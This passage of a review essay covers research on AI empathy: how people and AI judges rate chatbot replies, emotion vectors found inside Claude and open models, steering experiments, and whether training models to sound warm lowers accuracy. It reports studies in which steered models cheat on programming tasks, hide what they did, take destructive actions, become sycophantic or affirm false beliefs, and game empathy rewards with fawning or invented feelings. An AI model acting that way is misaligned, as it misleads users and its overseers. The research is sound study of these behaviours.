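Many studies have asked people to compare AI replies with human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. The participants read short descriptions of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from ChatGPT and one from a person, and rated how compassionate each reply was on a five-point scale.

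In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten volunteer writers. ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.08 and the writers' averaged 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. In the third experiment, the human writers were trained volunteers from a Canadian crisis line, and ChatGPT's replies again averaged higher, at 4.08 to 3.47. ChatGPT's advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

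However, the crisis volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, and raters found their written replies no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs. Either the training doesn't make people more compassionate or, more plausibly, volunteers use little of it in a short written reply to a stranger.

The results in medicine are similar. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health workers. Chatbots got significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 of them, and dermatologists got higher ratings than chatbots in the other two. Thirteen of the 15 studies had usable figures. Combining these gave chatbots an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations, so a chatbot's reply would be rated above a health worker's about 73 per cent of the time.

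That is a large effect, but the raters were all observers, not the patients who had asked the questions. Clinicians were answering their own patients in only two of the studies, and four used Reddit, where doctors answer strangers for free. Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated measures, usually a single question. The exception used an established ten-question scale and found an advantage of only 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest among the studies in the combined analysis that favoured a chatbot. One study can't show that better scales shrink the gap, but it would be worth repeating the others with the same scale.

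### What a label changes

In the best-known of these medical comparisons, clinicians rated answers to 195 questions from Reddit without knowing whether ChatGPT or a doctor had written them. They rated 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, took 65 of those questions and varied who readers believed had written the answers. Each of 1,454 participants read one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. Some had the wrong information about who wrote it.

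| | Readers told that a chatbot wrote it | Readers told that a doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctor's answer | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The text changed ratings by about one point and the label changed them by about 0.3. Readers gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers that they thought a doctor had written.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that labelling replies by author had a bigger effect. ChatGPT's lead over crisis volunteers was 0.83 points when participants didn't know who had written the replies and 0.38 when they did. Participants preferred ChatGPT's replies 74 per cent of the time without labels and 62 per cent with them.

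HEART hides who wrote each reply, which stops judges from marking one down because a machine wrote it. But people who use a chatbot usually know they are talking to a machine, so a test with anonymous replies may overstate how empathetic the chatbot will seem to them.

### Rating AI higher but choosing a human

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* used four studies with 691 participants to test whether people who find AI replies more empathetic also choose to receive them. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then chose between a deck of cards labelled "HUMAN" and one labelled "AI", and received a reply that actually came from the source they had chosen. In the fourth study, participants described their own experiences and received replies written for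 them.

Participants chose the human source between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the study. Yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. The researchers call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The size of AI's advantage depended heavily on who wrote the human replies, so a claim that AI is more empathetic than people means little unless it specifies which people. In the second study, research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale. In the third, the human replies came from crisis responders and from other people whose replies had stood out for their empathy, and the gap was only 0.18 points.

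Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen to receive. In the fourth study, 119 people rated one human reply and one AI reply. Anyone who had always chosen a human never rated an AI reply, so the comparison leaves out the people most averse to AI.

The results only partly support Perry's argument that empathy is valuable because it takes effort. Participants found replies that seemed to have taken more effort more empathetic, but they thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. They may have been judging how much work the reply would have taken a person.

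People can care about who is replying as well as what the reply says, which may explain the paradox. The widower might prefer a clumsy card from an old friend to a beautiful letter from a program. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, says that he might accept less empathetic support if it came from someone he knew really well. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, since the human writers in these studies were strangers. Some participants may distrust AI in general. In either case, a high empathy score is weak evidence that people will want a chatbot's support when a person is available.

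### Length and style

AI's advantage may come partly from people's tendency to rate longer replies as more empathetic. Howcroft and colleagues mention two studies in which chatbots seemed less empathetic when they had to be as brief as clinicians. In one, the chatbot's full-length answers scored higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its short answers did not score significantly higher.

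Rewarding length is sometimes reasonable, because a longer reply can deal with more of a patient's worries. When Ruben and colleagues had assistants code the Reddit answers for 13 features, the largest difference was that the doctors seemed more rushed. A patient who feels rushed may reasonably conclude that the doctor isn't very interested in her.

Researchers can test whether judges reward length itself by padding a reply with filler and seeing whether its score rises. *Judging the Judges* (2026) studied bias in AI judges using pairs of replies in which one had been padded or cut short. It also compared plain prose with text that had headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Two people preferred the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The human figure comes from only 30 pairs, so the exact gap is uncertain.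 A preference for formatting could distort empathy scores, because a grieving person probably doesn't want bullet points.

AI judges can also interpret a question differently from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI and human judges rated how wordy models' replies were. The AI judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the length of the text, compared with 0.44 for the human judges' ratings. People probably call a reply wordy when it is longer than it needs to be, while the AI judges seem to have rated something closer to length alone.

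A finding can depend on which model does the grading. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) used two models to grade the cognitive and affective empathy of AI replies about medical diagnoses. GPT-4o's grades suggested that the replies treated patients differently by age, but the difference was not significant when Claude 3.7 did the grading.

### Checking a score against something else

Empathy scores for models often lack the varied evidence that supported Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes an AI judge that graded conversations on nine aspects of empathy. To check its scores, the researchers had four other language models give 50 of the conversations a single overall mark. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.748.

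This suggests that the scores don't depend entirely on the wording of the marking scheme. But no people took part in the check, so if all five models score the same style of reply highly, their agreement could reflect that style. The rater that agreed most closely with the judge was another model from the same company.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, AI judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to agree with the models' descriptions of themselves, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A researcher who used only AI judges might have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate.

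An empathy benchmark may mostly measure general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that the "abilities" researchers infer from benchmark scores using standard statistical methods often just track model size. He proposes a method that accounts for both model size and errors in each benchmark. His data did not include empathy tests, but the warning applies to them, because a larger model may write better replies of every kind.

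HEART's rankings fit this explanation only partly. The larger of two Llama 3.1 models did better than the smaller one, but Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. HEART argues that supportive conversation is a separate ability from general reasoning. Haiku's result is consistent with that, but also with Haiku happening to write in a style that judges like. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether models that do well on HEART also do well on a test that style can't influence much, such as the empathic accuracy task, in which they would guess what a speaker was thinking.

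### When perception is what matters

For some purposes, developers should measure perceived empathy. If a service exists to make lonely people feel heard, its users are the best judges of whether it does. Cameron argues that researchers should take people at their word when they say they value AI's expressions of empathy. His colleague Joshua Wenger adds that AI may be most useful when no human is available, in which case it matters less that people would have preferred one.

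This is a good defence of asking users, but it doesn't justify most of the scores above, because observers and AI judges can only guess whether someone else would feel heard. The defence applies better to the fourth study of the choice paradox, in which people rated replies to their own experiences and knew who had written them. The AI replies still made them feel more heard, by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale.

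Empathy ratings may depend on whether people know who wrote a reply. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online emotional support in which people rated AI-assisted replies as more empathetic than human ones until they learned that AI had been involved.

Feeling heard is also only one thing a user might need. The widower felt heard by the con artist, and a questionnaire at the end of the call would have recorded that accurately. To know whether a chatbot is good for people, a developer must also measure something else, such as whether users are less lonely three months later.

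### Replies are not decisions

All these scores measure replies rather than decisions. Suppose a hospital's program refuses to move a child up the waiting list and then writes to her parents. It could express sadness at the news, acknowledge how frightened they must be, and ask how they are managing at home. The letter could get full marks on EPITOME whether the refusal was fair or the program had confused the child with another patient.

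None of the scores estimates how much weight the program gives to patients' welfare, because warmer letters would raise the scores without changing any decisions. To estimate that weight, a tester would have to ignore the letters, change the facts of the cases, and see which children the program moves up the list.

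## Emotion representations inside language models

Researchers can look inside a language model for what made it write a sympathetic refusal letter, since the letter alone doesn't show the cause. Inside the model, empathy would be a pattern of activity. So far, researchers have had more success with patterns for particular emotions, such as fear and desperation, than with a pattern for empathy.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. At each layer, the model's activity for a token is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. An emotion vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as "afraid". The further the activity lies in that direction, the more active the vector is.

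### From stories to vectors

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words.
2. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, without naming the emotion. This produced about 205,000 stories.
3. They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear.
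4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which removed what the stories had in common.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions in which it varied, and removed those from every vector.

Suppose the activity were only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) over the "sad" stories and (4, 4) over all stories. The fourth step would give a "sad" vector of (1, −2).

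To check that the vectors responded to meaning, the researchers wrote messages from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. In another version, the user felt great and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when he had taken 8,000 mg than when he had taken 1,000 mg. He expressed no fear in either case, so the vector was responding to the danger he was in rather than to his mood.

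The 171 vectors differed most along a direction running from fear and panic to joy and optimism. This direction had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The next largest difference was between serene emotions and angry or playful ones, and this direction had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is. Both comparisons used the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study of people.

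Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because much simpler programs might arrange emotion words in a similar way. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested a simple method that represents each word in a story as a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists, ignoring word order. Although the stories never named the emotion, the method picked the right one out of 12 in 41 to 51 per cent of them, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing. Identifying the emotion in a story is therefore weak evidence of anything sophisticated inside the model. The painkiller test is stronger evidence because its wording stays almost the same.

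### The same pattern in other models

Researchers can't inspect Claude's internal activity without Anthropic's help, so several have repeated the analysis on models that anyone can download. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used the version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained to act as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models.

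| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (best result) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B (best result) | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The valence result holds up well. Since it appears in a model with no assistant training, it probably comes from learning to predict human writing. The arousal result is less reliable. Hollowell found it only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions, and therefore did not count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found that it depended on which model had written the stories. With stories by Apertus, neither model's correlation with arousal exceeded 0.21.

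### Steering

A vector can be active without affecting what a model does. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding or subtracting the vector while the model runs and seeing what changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities. On average, the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if two activities started with equal ratings and the vector was added to one of them, the model would choose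 that one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile".

This is a little like the bodily signals that Damasio thought guide people's choices. But the researchers added the signals in the model from outside, and the experiment does not show that a model needs them to make choices.

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved in tests, for example by cheating on programming tasks it could not complete honestly. Adding "desperate" increased misconduct and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "nervous" also increased misconduct in one test, so a developer could not make the model safer just by removing unpleasant emotions.

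This effect is less clear in other models. The replication project *Gemotions* steered Gemma4-31B in a similar test, with 100 trials per setting. The model misbehaved in 86 per cent of trials without steering, 89 per cent with "desperate" added and 82 per cent with "calm" added. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Pleasant emotions and sycophancy

According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Claude study also linked positive emotion vectors such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" to sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's stated belief or wish even when it is wrong. Suppressing positive vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

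The post tests this in two other models, Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Adding the average of the "happy", "loving" and "proud" vectors made both more sycophantic. Subtracting it made Qwen somewhat harsher, but Gemma showed no harshness at any setting, so the trade-off between sycophancy and harshness may not be inevitable.

These emotions might increase sycophancy because they overlap with a desire for approval. The post tests this by taking a direction for approval-seeking and removing the part it shares with positive emotion. Steering Qwen with what remained gave a sycophancy rate of about 18 per cent, close to its normal 20 per cent. Steering with positive emotion still increased sycophancy after the part shared with approval-seeking was removed. These results count against the approval explanation, but don't show why positive emotion increases sycophancy.

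Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a clearer effect from arousal. In their tests, steering towards higher arousal made models more sycophantic and less likely to refuse requests. This is hard to reconcile with the Claude result, because "calm" is a low-arousal emotion. Sun and colleagues think steering works partly through individual words. It changes how likely the model is to produce words such as "sorry" and "can't", which refusals rely on, and "sure", which often starts an agreement. If they are right, an emotion vector could change an answer without producing anything like an emotional state. This explains refusals better than it explains cheating on a programming task, which takes several steps.

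### Desperate but composed

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "calm" representation, the model cheated more and its reasoning became frantic, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding the "desperate" representation increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

So an emotion vector can change what a model does without leaving any sign in the model's stated reasons. Someone who read only this model's reasoning could mistake a calm passion for reason, as Hume accused rationalists of doing. If a program moved Sheri up the waiting list and gave an orderly medical argument for it, something like sympathy could still have influenced the decision.

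The steering experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers added the "desperate" vector themselves. But in one programming task without steering, the vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests.

### Emotions, concepts or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the vectors track situations, such as running out of options, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would capture them. Peiris argues that if desperation itself were driving the cheating, increasing it should make the model sound desperate. This isn't a strong argument, since a desperate person can still write calmly.

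Peiris has better evidence from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the report's tests, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common and negative ones made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect as one for paranoia. Both might make the model treat its situation as calling for care. Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where the model hid what it had done. If they stayed flat while other signs of concealment were active, a developer who monitored only emotions would miss that kind of misconduct.

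In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think the vectors are closer to concepts of emotions than to emotions. They do not require an emotion to involve a body or conscious feeling, but they say it must reorganise how the whole system works, as fear does when it narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts until the danger has passed. In their view, Claude's vectors affect its output only as any other part of the context would. Evidence of sustained changes in a model's attention, processing speed and kinds of response would persuade them that it has emotions.

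Sofroniew and colleagues make a weaker claim. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts, whether or not the model feels anything. The steering results are good evidence for functional emotions in this sense, but they do not meet Goldenberg and Gross's stricter standard.

### Whose emotion is it?

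The vectors mostly track whatever emotion matters to the passage the model is reading or writing, so they also differ from moods. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" vector tracks the child's fear and may subside when the story ends. The researchers found no persistent activity that amounted to an emotional state, though a model can keep track of a character's emotions by looking back at earlier tokens.

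An active "sad" vector could therefore represent the widower's grief, the grief of someone in his anecdote, or the tone of the reply the model is about to write. To separate these, Sofroniew and colleagues used messages whose emotional tone differed from that of a good reply. The correlation between the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message and their activity just before the reply was only 0.11. The later activity also predicted the reply's emotional content better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier activity.

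Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, asked whether a model represents a user's feeling and carries it into its reply. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, using descriptions of situations that people had associated with ten emotions. They trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the model's internal activity. At the best layer it was right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A classifier that used only the words in the text was right 54.6 per cent of the time, so the internal activity added about nine percentage points.

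The researchers then had the model write 200 short replies as a medical assistant and measured its attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. The model gave emotional tokens in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the message. Nobody showed that an emotion-like state caused this difference, so it doesn't count as the narrowing of attention that Goldenberg and Gross describe.

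Finally, they measured how closely each message and reply matched the direction for the user's emotion, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average fell from 0.239 for messages to 0.125 for replies, and the match weakened in 77 per cent of cases. It weakened most for "furious" and "angry" but strengthened on average for "grateful".

Bollepally and colleagues compare the first result to cognitive empathy. They define affective empathy as responding appropriately to another person's emotion, rather than sharing it. By that definition, a weaker match could be a good sign, because a furious patient rarely wants a furious reply. It could also mean that training has made the model's replies cheerful whatever the user feels. It is unclear which, because nobody rated the replies. Some messages also expressed little emotion for the model to match, including one labelled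 "furious" that read only "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday."

### Looking for an empathy vector

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, looked directly for empathy in three small models, using EPITOME scores for interpretations and emotional reactions as stand-ins for cognitive and affective empathy. The study found a direction for each by comparing the models' activity on high-scoring and low-scoring replies. Both directions were detectable in all three models.

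Adding the affective direction raised Qwen's score for emotional reactions by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2. That was about 26 per cent of the gap between its normal replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The equivalent figures were 8 per cent for Llama and 4 per cent for Gemma. It is unclear whether people would notice even the largest change. Six volunteers who were meant to judge it got 23 of 42 practice comparisons right, which is close to chance.

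Adding the cognitive direction had no measurable effect, but the scoring program may have been unable to detect one. When Jisun gave it 16 pairs of equally warm replies in which one reply showed more understanding, its scores did not reliably distinguish them. Removing the direction did lower Gemma's cognitive score, from 0.31 to 0.11, and shorter replies did not fully explain the drop. Developers can find directions linked to empathetic writing, but can't yet use them to adjust empathy reliably.

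Claude's "loving" vector may reflect a general readiness to be nice rather than empathy. It became more active before Claude's reply in all eight of the conversations that Sofroniew and colleagues used to separate the user's emotions from the reply's. In one, the user had lost his job after 15 years, but in another, the user was pleased to have learned that 3,000-year-old honey from Egyptian tombs was still edible. That user had no distress to share or relieve. The vector's link with sycophancy is another reason to doubt that it measures empathy, since someone who cared about a user would sometimes have to disagree with him.

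A better test of concern would require the model to give something up to help the user. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) used scenarios in which helping a distressed person conflicts with completing a task, so it comes closer to measuring a welfare weight. According to Jisun, the study detected a direction for this kind of empathy almost perfectly, but the effects of steering varied between models. The study itself concludes that the conflict between helping the person and completing the task makes steering harder.

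## Whether a more empathetic model is less accurate

Two research teams disagree about whether training a chatbot to sound caring makes it worse at telling people they are wrong. Both treat empathy as a quality that people perceive in replies. They changed how warm a model sounded, then counted its mistakes.

### Five models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, and so to see the model as friendly and trustworthy. They scored warmth with GPT-2, a small, old language model, by calculating how likely a reply would be after openings such as "My friend said" and after openings such as "The stranger said". The better a reply fits the friendly openings, the higher its score.

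To make models warmer, the researchers started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the results, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

The original and warm models then answered the same questions from four tests. The originals got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, and the warm models did worse on all four.

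| Test | What it covers | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common false beliefs | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 points after allowing for differences between tests and models, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), which has the same title, most models will say that coughing can't stop a heart attack, but a warm one might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

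The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question. It shrank to 5.2 when the user admired or deferred to the model, and anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models made more mistakes on these questions too, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than theirs. The gap was largest, at 12.1 points, when the user also expressed an emotion, as a grieving man might when asking a chatbot whether he is right that a herbal remedy could replace his heart tablets. Overall, warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a false belief.

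### The cold control

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher on average after adjusting for length.

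The most important check was to train three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be "cold" (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

The researchers suggest two reasons why warmth might make a model less accurate. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may have learned this habit from human writing. People who rate replies during training may also prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

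### The same conversations with no change of tone

In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that a fair test also needs a comparison with models trained on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. They rebuilt the set of conversations, made it about ten times larger, and used it to fine-tune small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They trained some copies on ChatGPT's original replies and others on warm rewrites.

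Three of their tests also appear in the earlier study. Averaged over the three models, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 |

Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which consisted of conversations with many turns, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. A model that adapts to long conversations may get worse at answering single questions.

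The original replies also lowered all three models' empathy scores on a counselling test, by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Warm replies raised Llama's score by 0.8 points and DeepSeek's by 0.9. Those two models became much warmer with little or no extra loss of accuracy, which is the best evidence that warmth need not make a model less accurate.

### Tone matched to the task

Shi and colleagues next built a smaller set of 4,803 training examples from sources that resemble their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the source, with direct replies for mathematics, logic and law, firm replies to mistaken users, professional replies for medicine and safety, and warm replies only for emotional support.

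In this experiment, training models to be uniformly warm did little damage to their factual accuracy. Llama and DeepSeek did as well as before on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and Qwen lost only 2 or 3 points. None of the training examples came from those two tests, so training on the test questions doesn't explain the scores. The evidence would be stronger if the models had become much warmer. On the counselling test, Llama and DeepSeek gained only about 0.1 points and Qwen lost 0.4, although the team's other empathy scorers usually ranked the warm models highest.

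Honesty is harder to explain away. A test called MASK checks whether a model contradicts, under pressure, what it says when someone asks it plainly. One item demands an article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The percentages of honest responses were:

| Model | Before training | Uniform warmth | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

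Uniform warmth made all three models less honest, and each did better with matched tone. The two versions of the training set contained the same questions, so a mismatch with the tests can't explain the difference. But nobody trained a version with neutral replies, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from harm done by warmth and how much from the firm replies to mistaken users. In the earlier training on conversations, however, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies, though matched tone again did best.

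Shi and colleagues' experiments with prompts also suggest that warmth itself may reduce accuracy. When they gave Llama the warmth instructions from the earlier study, its accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43 to 22 per cent, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 74 to 58. Mismatched training data can't explain these drops, because a prompt doesn't retrain the model. However, part of the difference may be because the comparison prompt told the model to focus on accuracy and the warm one didn't.

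The same instructions raised Llama's mathematics score from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because their detail helped it to organise its reasoning. They lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73 to 62, but TriviaQA accepts only particular wordings, so a correct but chatty answer could be marked wrong. The effect of a warm prompt seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

The reply provides little evidence about false beliefs. In its sycophancy test, the model reads a description of a user with an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, and then gives its own view. Before any extra training, the three models already sided with the user about 94 to 96 per cent of the time, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic on this test.

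### What would decide between them

The two controls differ in several ways besides tone.

| | Cold control | Unchanged-tone control |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Who wrote the replies | GPT-4o | ChatGPT, by 2023 |
| Result | Little or no loss of accuracy | About as much loss as with warm replies |

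Comparing the warm models with models fine-tuned on cold or unchanged replies does not isolate the effect of warmth. The cold replies were concise and direct, which might improve accuracy and hide some of the damage from fine-tuning. An older version of ChatGPT wrote the unchanged replies, while GPT-4o wrote the warm ones. If imitating the older replies made the models less accurate for reasons unrelated to tone, warmth would look less harmful by comparison.

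Both teams could also be right about the models they tested. In the first study, Llama-8b was the only warm model to lose general knowledge, which suggests that fine-tuning damages small models more easily. The second team used only small models and trained them on more conversations, with larger adjustments at each step. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the new style is warm.

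A researcher could settle much of this by having one model rewrite the same replies in neutral, warm and cold styles, checking that the facts stayed the same, and fine-tuning small and large models on each version with identical settings. After repeating each run several times, she would ask the models factual questions with and without expressions of sadness and false beliefs. If the warm models made more mistakes than the neutral ones, the cause would be warmth, but if both got worse by the same amount, it would be the training data.

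Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to factual questions, and their warm models didn't consistently lose more accuracy than the originals. But they used the models trained on the smaller, task-matched set, and the users in these questions didn't state false beliefs. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the finding that warm models give in more easily to mistaken users, though that finding also needs the neutral comparison.

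### Empathy as a reward

Fine-tuning on rewritten replies gives a model examples of warmth to imitate. Developers can also reward a model for empathy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, calculate the reward in five steps:

1. The model reads a message, writes a short analysis of the person's situation and feelings, and then writes a reply.
2. An AI judge scores the analysis for how well it understands the person.
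3. The judge gives the reply one score for how well it expresses empathy and another for how supported the person would feel.
4. The judge also gives a "bystander" score, which covers clarity, accuracy and freedom from flattery.
5. A formula combines the four scores into the reward.

If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three empathy scores and *s* is the bystander score, all on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

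reward = 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*) − 0.5 × (1 − *s*)

The first part of the reward is a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, whereas their ordinary average is 0.70. If the bystander score is 0.6, a penalty of 0.2 is subtracted, leaving a reward of 0.34. Very long replies lose a little more.

These penalties exist because models exploit rewards that lack them. When Wang and colleagues weakened or removed the bystander penalty, the model learned to write fawning replies that didn't solve the person's problem. Removing the penalty entirely raised the model's warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but lowered its overall score for emotional intelligence from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100.

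One of the paper's examples suggests another way to game the reward. Emily, who looks after her baby at home, writes that the baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The trained model calls such moments "a little bittersweet", and in the paper's illustration Emily is delighted that it understands how tired she is, though she never mentioned being tired in her message. The judge is supposed to mark down feelings that have no basis in the text, but a reward for finding hidden feelings may still lead a model to invent them.

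The bystander also judges accuracy without an answer key. Shi and colleagues trained one small model with the PERM recipe, and its counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35 to 29 per cent and its honesty score on MASK fell from 26 to 20 per cent, while its mathematics and TruthfulQA scores didn't change. This was a single run with no neutral comparison, so it is weak evidence that the empathy reward caused the losses.

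*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the reward on a simulated user's mood. A language model plays the user, who has a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updates a mood score between 0 and 100 and writes back. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100, regardless of how the model reached that score.

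This training raised a small model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. However, the test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so some of the gain may come from learning what simulated users respond well to. The model's score for everyday chat, also with simulated users, rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

Wang and colleagues argue that their reward is hard to game because the simulator reasons through each change of mood consistently. They also show that the model didn't succeed just by writing longer replies. But a consistent simulator can still reward the wrong thing. Praise became much more common during training, and the model was instructed to improve its friend's mood. A man who has quarrelled with his brother may well feel better if he is told it was all his brother's fault, even if that isn't true.

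The model's scores in mathematics, programming and following instructions stayed about the same. None of those tests measures whether it would correct a mistaken user, and the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also did well on standard tests.

Newer rewards account for the individual user. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) extends PERM to replies that draw on stored memories of a user's past and preferences. This could help a model comfort users in the way that suits them best, but it could also teach the model what they like to hear.

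### Advice that takes the user's side

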